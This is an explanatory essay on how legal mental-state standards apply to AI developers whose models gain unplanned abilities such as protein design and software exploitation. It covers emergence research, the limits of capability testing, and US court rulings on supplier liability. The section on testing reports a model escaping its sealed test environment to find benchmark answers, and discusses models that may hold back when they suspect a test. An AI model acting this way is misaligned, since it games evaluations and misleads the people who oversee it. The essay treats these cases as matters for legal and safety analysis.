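# Mental State Standards for AI Developers Whose Models Gain Unplanned Capabilities

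## Background: how models gain abilities and how the law grades mental states

A mental state standard specifies what a person or company must have intended, known, suspected or overlooked for a court to hold them responsible for a harm. Criminal lawyers call this mental state *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Judges and legislators created these standards for people who understood their tools fairly well, such as drivers and factory owners. Developers of general-purpose AI models are a harder case because their models can do things nobody planned.

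Protein design is a recent example of an ability that people did not expect from a general model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, an announcement of November 24, 2026, reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins, with lab evidence of binding across five chosen targets. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. Biologists had mostly used specialized models to design proteins. 东方财富网's *AI制药迎强力加持？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the announcement, gives two examples: RFdiffusion, which generates a protein's backbone, and ProteinMPNN, which assigns a sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) to that backbone.

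*OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a partner company, Onava, made 322 very small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed and found evidence of binding in 35 of them (10.9%). Of those 35, 18 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest target. The model did much better when researchers gave it a known structure and asked for a new sequence to fit it. For one target, 85% of those designs bound.

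The ability has limits. In the first round of small-protein designs, a specialized model assigned the amino acid sequences, and two others filtered the candidates before Onava made any. OpenAI's models are also still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. Its best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1.0 is a perfect match, while a dedicated predictor averaged 0.93. Some benchmark scores may also reflect memory, since the test structures were public. To address this, OpenAI gave the model an unpublished structure, according to 东方财富网. The model wrote two sequences for it, which differed from the original at 52 and 58 of 90 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The sample is small, but the results are hard to explain as recall.

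*OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news item by らぼまる, relays OpenAI's report that one model can handle different protein design tasks from new instructions alone, without retraining for each. It also relays the company's view, based on the steps the models write out, that they combine general knowledge of mathematics and the natural sciences when they work on a protein. "Intrinsic" therefore means that the models produce designs without calling on a specialized biology model. OpenAI may still have trained them with proteins in mind, and whether it did determines whether protein design is an unplanned capability, meaning one that the developer did not set as a goal of training.

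GPT-4b micro, an earlier OpenAI model described in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, has a planned capability: skill with proteins. Staff trained it on protein data that they had enriched with evolutionary and functional context, and they tracked its scores on protein benchmarks as they scaled it up, so nobody could later call that skill a surprise. GPT-6's capabilities may fall anywhere between planned and purely accidental.

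### How developers build a general model

The first stage is pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and code and have the model predict what comes next, adjusting its parameters (internal numbers, of which there may be trillions) after each guess. The only goal at this stage is better prediction. But predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry, so the model learns chemistry, along with many other things that nobody specified.

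The developer then trains the model further by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that human raters prefer, and having it practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. At this stage the developer does choose goals, but the gains extend beyond them. A model that gets better at writing code and working through long problems also gets better at other tasks that depend on those skills, which now appear to include protein design.

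Developers then add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters that block suspicious questions and answers, and watch accounts for misuse. These measures limit what users can get out of the model but generally leave the ability itself in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to explain it. A capability here means something a model can do when competently prompted or equipped, whether or not it does so unasked.

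Finally, the developer releases the model through an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or as a file of parameters that anyone can download. Users then connect the model to new tools, train it further on their own data and find better prompts, so people can discover an ability months after release, even in a model that has not changed. If the developer has published the parameters, it cannot take them back, and outsiders can train the model to stop refusing requests.

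No one in this process specifies what the finished model will be able to do. Engineers choose the data, size and training methods and then have to find out what the model can do, whereas a car's engineers decide how quickly the car must stop and then build brakes to match. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for AI, notes that people often call these models "black boxes" and that they may show capabilities their creators did not expect. Researchers disagree about how much a careful developer could have foreseen.

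### Dangerous-capability tests

Developers therefore learn about abilities by testing for them. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can give serious help with grave harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. They also often switch off its safeguards.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a typical case. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an OpenAI model before its limited release on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI disabled the model's biological-risk filters for the tests. The model scored higher than any the team had tested before on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also did very well at practical tasks, including carrying out protein design workflows. SecureBio saw this ability about five months before OpenAI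 announced a closely related one in November. The two abilities are not the same, because a protein design workflow may rely on specialized software.

Tests of hacking ability follow the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company ran the model without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one, up from its predecessor's 78.5%. OpenAI concluded that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

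A good result on such a test is strong evidence that the ability exists, but a poor result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because different prompts or better tools might have brought it out. Refusals make poor results even less reliable. In another pre-release evaluation, SecureBio found that two older models declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology tests, yet scored higher than the new model on the questions they did answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have badly underrated the older models. Ignoring refusals could also overrate a model, since the questions it agrees to answer may be the easier ones. A developer whose tests found no such ability can therefore be honestly mistaken about its own product, and the law needs some way to distinguish honest mistakes from other kinds.

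### The ladder of mental states

The standard American classification of mental states comes from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 1962. The Code is not itself law, but many states drew on it when they rewrote their criminal codes. Section 2.02 sets out four mental states, from most to least blameworthy. A driver who hits a cyclist can illustrate all four.

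A person acts with *purpose* when causing the result is their conscious object. The driver sees the cyclist, wants to hurt him and steers at him.

A person acts with *knowledge* when they are aware that a fact is true, or practically certain that a result will follow. Here the driver is late and cuts across a road packed with a cycle race, bearing no one ill will but knowing that the car is bound to hit somebody. Knowledge concerns facts. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes do not require the defendant to have known that the conduct was illegal. Courts often accept willful blindness in place of knowledge. A person is willfully blind when they deliberately avoid confirming what they believe is probably true.

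*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. A driver is reckless if a mechanic warns him that his brakes are failing and he understands the danger but takes a steep road into town anyway, hoping for the best. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, so taking a trivial risk does not count.

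*Negligence* covers the driver who has not had the brakes checked in six years and has never thought about them. This driver saw no risk, but a reasonable person would have. For criminal negligence, the Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care. An injured person who sues for money usually has to prove only an ordinary lapse in care.

*Strict liability*, which ranks below these, is liability for causing harm, without proof of fault. In Germany, the registered keeper of the car generally owes the cyclist compensation even if the mechanic passed the brakes last week and they fail because of a flaw that no inspection would have caught. Strict liability is rare for serious crimes and much more common in civil law, above all for defective products.

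Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk. If two people drive with equally bad brakes, the one whose mechanic warned them faces much more serious legal consequences than the one who never had the brakes checked. A dangerous-capability test can give an AI developer the same kind of warning.

The legally relevant state of mind is the defendant's at the time of the act. A developer that learns of an ability six months after release did not knowingly release a model with that ability. But if it keeps offering the model, it does so knowingly each further day.

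### One mental state for each element

A crime consists of elements, the separate facts that a prosecutor must prove. Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, the prosecutor must show the required mental state for each material element, so it is not enough to ask whether a developer "knew" in general. The same person can know one fact, suspect another and be ignorant of a third.

Suppose the driver lends the car to a friend, knowing that it can do 200 kilometres an hour and half suspecting that the friend has been drinking. The friend races another car through the town centre, which the driver never considered, and a cyclist gets hurt. Whether the driver "knew" depends on which of these facts one means.

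A developer whose model someone else misuses is in much the same position, and the case divides into four elements:

- The capability: what the model can do when competently prompted or equipped.
- The risk of harm: the chance that the ability leads to serious harm, given the safeguards and the people who have access.
- The third party's misuse: what a particular user actually does with the model.
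- The injury: the resulting damage to people or property.

The third element drops out when a model causes harm with no ill-meaning user involved, as an agent acting on its own might.

In the protein case, OpenAI plainly knows of the capability because it announced it. Its knowledge of the risk of harm is less clear. The skill that finds a protein to block a disease might, in principle, help someone design a harmful one. OpenAI already filters dangerous biological requests, so it is evidently aware of this general kind of risk. But a finding of recklessness would depend on how large it believes the risk from protein design to be. A company that knows its model can design proteins does not thereby know whether any particular user plans to misuse it or cause injury.

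The difference between knowledge and purpose can decide a case. To convict a developer of aiding a user's crime, a prosecutor must generally show that the developer acted with the purpose of seeing that crime succeed, according to Just Security. Proof that the developer knew of the capability does not establish that purpose. The standard for civil negligence is much lower, and the plaintiff must show that a reasonable developer would have seen the risk and done more about it.

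### Who applies the standards

Private plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors can all apply these standards to a company, and a single car crash involved all three. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The victim's family had civil claims, which Uber settled within weeks. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test self-driving cars on the state's roads. After a year, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show at the time of the crash. Just Security interprets the decision as a sign of how hard it is to prosecute the creators of autonomous technology unless they could clearly foresee the harm or disregarded a risk they knew about.

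The differences come partly from what each party has to prove. An injured person who sues must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and can usually rely on negligence or, for a defective product, strict liability. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for most serious crimes includes proving at least recklessness. The defendant may well be a company, which has no mental state of its own, so American courts look at those of its people. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a corporation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

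The standard regulators must meet depends on the statute, and ranges from strict liability for some fines to proof of a deliberate violation for the most severe penalties. Regulators can also often act before anyone gets hurt, which the other two mostly cannot do. A licensing authority worried about a model's abilities has to consider only the capability and the risk of harm, and does not need to prove misuse or injury.

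## How far unplanned capabilities can be foreseen

When a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer may say that nobody foresaw it. This may mean that the developer did not want the ability, that the developer did not expect it, that no one could have expected it, or that no one noticed it until the model was in use. Some of these can be true when others are false, and they have different legal effects.

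### Four meanings of "nobody foresaw it"

Two drugs show how the meanings of "unplanned" can differ. Pfizer was testing sildenafil as a heart drug in the early 1990s when men in its trials began to report erections. Pfizer had not intended this effect but knew about it when it began selling the drug as Viagra in 1998. Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The company had not tested it on pregnant animals, and people still argue about whether a careful company of the 1950s would have done so.

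An *unintended* ability is the same as an unplanned capability. Lack of intent is a good defense to a charge that requires purpose, but not to one that requires only knowledge or recklessness, because people can knowingly sell a product with an effect they never wanted. If sildenafil's side effect had been dangerous, Pfizer could not have excused itself by saying it had been looking for a heart drug.

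An ability is *unforeseen by this developer* if the people at the company did not expect it. Knowledge and recklessness both require awareness, so surprise is a defence to claims based on either, unless the company deliberately avoided finding out. Surprise alone does not defeat a negligence claim, because the court compares the developer with a reasonable one.

An ability is *unforeseeable by anyone* if no one could have expected it from the science of the time. A developer that can show this will normally defeat a negligence claim. In much of Europe, the same showing may even defeat a strict liability claim over a defective product, because the development-risk defence protects a producer when no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But a claim of unforeseeability is hard to sustain, because one published warning from a competent outsider may be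 enough to refute it.

An ability is *undetected until after release* if the developer learned of it only once people were using the model. The developer therefore lacked actual knowledge on release day, but this does not by itself excuse the developer, because the cause could have been bad luck, poor testing or a decision not to look.

"Foreseeable" can also mean either foreseeable before training or foreseeable before release. Before training, a developer can only forecast from its plan what the model will be able to do, but before release it can test the finished model. Researchers have mostly debated forecasting before training, whereas most legal claims will concern harm that followed a release. A developer may have been unable to predict an ability from its training plan even though it could easily have found that ability by testing the finished model.

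### The dispute over sudden abilities

Developers can very accurately forecast a planned model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, parameters and computing power, and the curve has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But the law is concerned with specific abilities, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer, and loss does not directly measure those.

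Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that many specific abilities do not improve smoothly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They plotted published results for five model families against the computing power used in training. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbed steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

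The survey describes how OpenAI's researchers wrongly predicted what a model would need to do well on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, one of the largest models of its day with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one version of the test. The researchers suspected its architecture or training method and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's later model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, scored well above chance.

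Model size is also an unreliable warning sign. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, possibly because Google had trained PaLM on better data. One team found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model.

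A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jumps mostly to how researchers score the tests. Suppose a question has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. The table shows how this plays out for four imaginary models of increasing size.

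| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits, out of five | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |

The middle column rises by exactly one digit at each step, but the right-hand column makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A short test strengthens this illusion. On 100 questions, the smallest model would score zero nearly four times out of five, and a tester would conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

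The paper's general version assumes, for illustration, that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*: loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token (a word or part of a word) right is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α). If tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is about *p*^*L*. The apparent jump in accuracy is more sudden for longer answers. The paper acknowledges that tokens are not independent, but the resulting curves closely resemble the published ones.

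Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this on two arithmetic tasks, using four models of the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to jump on longer answers. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests on which Wei and colleagues had drawn, at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods showed any emergence, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option highest. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where no one had reported any, by choosing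 a strict enough scoring method.

Dangerous abilities may still appear suddenly even if partial-credit scores improve smoothly. An attack on a computer network that fails at the last step gives the attacker very little, so for many dangers the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved on several tasks while scores stayed flat, and pointed out that this did not predict the model size at which scores would rise. The mirage paper is more relevant to whether a developer can claim it saw no warning. A developer that records only complete successes may see nothing but zeros until the ability appears, even though partial credit could have shown it improving.

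Government testers already measure partial progress. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose parameters anyone can download. The testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, more than halfway, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. A pass-or-fail score might have made K3 look harmless despite this progress.

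Several researchers have replied that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, one of the smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. This score rewards a model for putting more probability on the right option. For example, two models might ignore the question, with one always giving each of four options 25% and the other always giving the first option 70% and the rest 10% each. If the right answers are evenly spread, both models are right a quarter of the time, but the first gets a much better Brier score. The score can therefore improve smoothly while a model learns nothing about the subject. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper proposes instead that abilities appear when loss falls to a certain threshold. Developers track loss throughout training,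 but they could use it to foresee an ability only if someone already knew the threshold for that ability.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks on which performance jumped even when testers gave partial credit, including French-English translation and questions about the periodic table. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responds to the mirage critique by examining the internals of small models with continuous measures, and still finds discontinuous behaviour. Others doubt that these are new abilities. One team cited in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* attributes them to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

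The dispute remains open, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, presents both sides. Researchers now spend more effort on forecasting individual scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance improves steadily with model size on some tasks, levels off on others and worsens on a few, so no single formula fits them all. It trains a small neural network to extrapolate a model's scores on a task from its past scores and its loss. Across 66 tasks, the network's accuracy predictions were off by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for an older method based on a fixed curve. The network also worked on model families and tasks it had not been trained on.

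That accuracy is high enough to be useful, but it is an average, and developers care most about rare large errors. The method also forecasts scores only on existing tests, so it cannot forecast an ability that no one has thought to measure.

The later stages of training add more uncertainty. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), they often bring out latent abilities, so models trained with the same computing power can differ widely. The paper therefore estimates roughly the best score that models of a given size reach, instead of a particular model's score. This upper estimate is more useful to a developer worried about danger. It also makes it harder for the developer to claim that a capability was a surprise, because the developer can look up what the best models of the same size already do.

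### Hacking skill as a by-product of general training

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, is an unusually informative case because the company tried to remove an ability from the model and published the results. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning (practice with automatic rewards) on hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws improved steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

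Maier's conclusion that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose may be true, but it is generous. Moonshot chose to include security tasks in the exercises, and whether the hacking skill was unplanned depends on what those tasks were and why Moonshot chose them. A developer that teaches a model to find flaws so that it can repair them is planning a capability very close to hacking.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related training data and exercises for the public release but kept the general coding ones. Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The version without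 the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%.

The model gained 57 points on its predecessor without the cuts and 48 with them, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained despite the effort to prevent it. The most likely reason is that breaking into a program takes much the same skills as repairing it: reading unfamiliar code, working out what happens in unusual cases, writing something that runs, and trying again when it doesn't. But Moonshot's filters may also have missed some material, and K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

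Moonshot could credibly make only one of the four claims, that it did not intend the capability, and the security exercises weaken even that. It watched the capability grow, and had already measured it when it announced that it would publish the parameters by November 4. Its marketing also says that each increase in reinforcement learning brings "stable, predictable returns". That line is about the model's capabilities in general, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still quote it. Moonshot defends the release by saying that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders too. These arguments concern the risk of harm, not whether the company knew of the capability.

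The claim that the ability was unintended is stronger for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

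Anthropic's staff were struck by how much better the model was than earlier ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call its skill a "step-change". They were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also judged it a step up, but in a field that was already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Anyone following those tests would have expected the next model to be better at hacking, but the size of the improvement was harder to foresee. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests at launch, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, not only those for hacking.

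Anthropic found the ability before any general release, and Cheng and colleagues say it was one of the main reasons for holding the model back. The company gave access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. A developer can therefore detect an unintended ability before general release, even one larger than it expected.

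### How much tests miss

Anthropic's tests worked, but other tests miss abilities that a better prompt would have brought out. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This raised the largest models' scores on mathematical word problems without any change to the models. In 2022 outside researchers showed that large models in the family of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, reason better if the user adds an instruction to think step by step. An evaluator in 2020 who asked for answers directly would have underrated such models, however carefully they applied the existing methods.

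Testers also have limited time and money. AISI has acknowledged that its set-up probably somewhat understates the full ability of open-weight models, because it did not look for the best methods for each one. An attacker interested in one model has a strong reason to look for them.

Chance also affects whether testing reveals a capability. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI tested a newer version of the model a month after the Mythos Preview announcement. It completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. If 30% is its true success rate on Cooling Tower, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, ten attempts will all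 fail about nine times out of ten, but a criminal who makes a thousand will probably succeed several times.

AISI's second test also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The improvement came from a newer version of the model with the same product name, not from better elicitation. A developer that relied on the April results in May would have been describing an earlier version of its model. The date of a test and the exact version tested may therefore matter as much to a court as the score.

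Models can also behave differently because a task looks like a test. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew attention in August 2026 for escaping its sealed test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online. Such cheating makes a model look more able than it is, but testers who notice it can discount the result. Moonshot, for example, gave a zero to competitors' runs in which the model looked up the answers to one of its tests.

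The opposite error, a score that understates what a model can do, is more dangerous. Some models write, while working through a task, that they suspect they are being tested. The suspicion alone does little damage to a capability test, since the testers tell the model outright what to do. AISI, for example, explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the networks it had prepared. But a model that suspects a test might hold back, and its low score would look just like that of a model that lacks the skill. One check is to train the model a little further on the task and see whether it improves suspiciously fast. That takes more work than asking questions, and a developer that skips it has weaker grounds for relying on a low score.

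### What a developer can predict, and what it has to find out

The kind of ability a model will gain is usually the easiest thing to predict. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the main dangers expected from future general models: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, hacking at a level that could cause catastrophic harm, and escaping human control through deception. It also noted that AI systems already helped people write and debug code, and that the same skills could be used to find flaws in software. Anthropic says this is how Mythos Preview became good at hacking three years later. Several of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. A leading developer that now claims no one could have foreseen hacking ability has to account for what people in its own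 industry published in 2023.

The same paper warns that dangerous capabilities "can arise unexpectedly". A developer might quote that in its defence, but the paper treats it as a reason for precaution. Since no one can reliably say which model will be the first to have such an ability, it advises regulators to assume that the next generation could have it, and developers to test before release. It contrasts general models with narrow systems built for a dangerous purpose. When one group set a drug-discovery program to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, the program identified more than 40,000 candidates. Harm from such a system is intended, or at least foreseen. The danger from a general model is foreseeable as a possibility, but only testing can show whether it is real.

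Developers predict the timing and degree of capability gains much less well than their direction. In early 2026, a developer could safely forecast that models would get better at hacking, but a forecast that Anthropic's next model would raise the CyberGym score by 16.5 points would have been close to a guess. This uncertainty gives a developer limited help against a negligence claim, because negligence generally requires that the developer could foresee the general kind of harm, not its exact extent. It matters more for recklessness, which depends on how large a risk the developer actually believed it was taking.

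Once a model exists, the developer can replace much of the forecasting with testing. Moonshot and Anthropic both measured hacking skill before release, and SecureBio did the same for an earlier OpenAI model's skill at protein design workflows. Such tests cost money and can delay a launch, but scientific methods usually exist to test for the dangers on the 2023 list. A low score is provisional, and how far a developer may rely on it depends on how many attempts the developer allowed, how hard it tried to bring out the capability, and whether it tested the version it went on to sell.

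The claim that no one could have foreseen an ability is most plausible when the ability appears on no published list and no existing test measures it, or when it depends on a tool or prompting method invented after the release.

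## Intent: can a developer intend an ability it did not build?

A developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous ability will usually say it never intended that ability. How much this denial helps depends on which of two legal meanings of "intent" applies. In the narrow meaning, intent is purpose, so a person intends only the results they act to bring about. In the wide meaning, a person also intends any result they know is practically certain to follow from their act, whether or not they want it.

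A driver who cuts across a packed cycle race, wishing no one harm, intends to hit somebody only in the wide sense of the word. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, adopts that sense. It treats someone who goes ahead knowing that a consequence is "certain, or substantially certain" as having desired it. The Model Penal Code instead classes awareness that a result is practically certain as knowledge, which is not enough for a crime that requires purpose.

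### Three developers with the same hacking skill

Suppose three companies each release a model that can break into computer networks. The first rewarded its model for successful break-ins because it wanted to sell the model to security teams. The second trained its model to write and repair code, and expected it to learn hacking as well. The third also trained its model for coding, and was astonished when testers found that it could hack.

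The company that rewarded its model for break-ins had the purpose of teaching it to hack. The company's motive was protective, but a locksmith who teaches lock-picking still intends the pupils to be able to pick locks. The model's hacking skill was therefore planned.

The company that expected hacking skill did not aim for it, so it could have intended that skill only in the wide sense, which depends on how certain the company was, and of what. It may have been practically certain that improving the model's programming would make it somewhat better at hacking, but only guessing whether the model could complete a 32-step attack. If it thought a serious ability was 70% likely, it took a risk, which is a matter of recklessness, not intent. Experience can make a company nearly certain of what it once guessed, however. Moonshot removed the security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and most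 of the gain in hacking skill remained. If it trains another model in the same way, it will find it much harder to say that it was unsure.

The surprised company did not intend the skill in either sense when it trained the model. But after its testers reported the skill, it chose to release a model that it knew could hack.

None of this shows that any of the companies intended a crime. Making something that a burglar could use is generally legal. Even the company that rewarded break-ins may have wanted only defenders to use its model.

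### Supplying something that others misuse

The US Supreme Court has ruled on suppliers of this kind three times since 2023, and the supplier won each time without a dissenting vote. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that makes a company liable if it "aids and abets" international terrorism. The family said the companies knew that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little about it. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack itself. The companies' algorithms recommended some ISIS content to some users, but they handled everybody's content the same way.

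A developer that offers one model to everyone on equal terms is in a similar position to a social network, but it is more closely involved in two respects. A model asked for attack code may write the code itself, whereas Twitter carries messages that other people write. Developers also watch accounts for misuse, so they may know a good deal about a particular customer. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks could fare worse than social networks for that reason. A plaintiff would still have to connect the developer to a specific wrong, and a general awareness that criminals use the model would not be enough.

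*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned seven American gun manufacturers whose weapons reached Mexican drug cartels through dishonest dealers. Justice Kagan's opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepts that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law. That knowledge did not make them accomplices, because an accomplice must take part in the crime as something they wish to bring about. Failing to stop someone else's crime rarely counts as taking part in it.

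Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. By Mexico's own account, the gun makers treated dishonest dealers the same as honest ones. They also sold through independent distributors, and Mexico did not name the dealers it accused of breaking the law.

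The Court also found nothing culpable in the guns' design. Cartels like military-style rifles, but so do many ordinary buyers, and federal law did not require the tamper-proof serial numbers that Mexico wanted. Hacking skill is also useful to both criminals and legitimate users, such as security teams that need a model to find flaws. On this reasoning, a developer does not become an accomplice by leaving the skill in or omitting a filter. It may still be negligent. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting because a federal statute bars most negligence suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, and that statute does not protect AI developers.

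The most restrictive ruling is the Supreme Court's March 25, 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox is an internet provider whose subscribers illegally downloaded music. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that Cox received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court reversed, holding that a supplier is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, and that continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough to show intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show intent in only two ways. The supplier must have either induced the infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it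 marketed its software to former Napster users, or tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to closing off every other theory, such as ordinary aiding and abetting. *Cox* is a copyright case, so a court hearing a suit over a cyberattack need not follow it. *Cox* has already helped AI companies in copyright cases. After the ruling, the New York Times and the Daily News agreed to drop their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The judge dismissed that claim for good in August.

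A general-purpose model has too many lawful uses for the whole model to be called tailored to infringement, but a plaintiff can target a smaller part of what the developer supplies. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over scripts that NVIDIA allegedly gave customers for downloading The Pile, a training dataset that included about 196,640 books. NVIDIA replied that its software framework was a general tool like Cox's internet service. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the court considered only the scripts, which the authors said had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and let the claim proceed. The authors have yet to prove their allegations.

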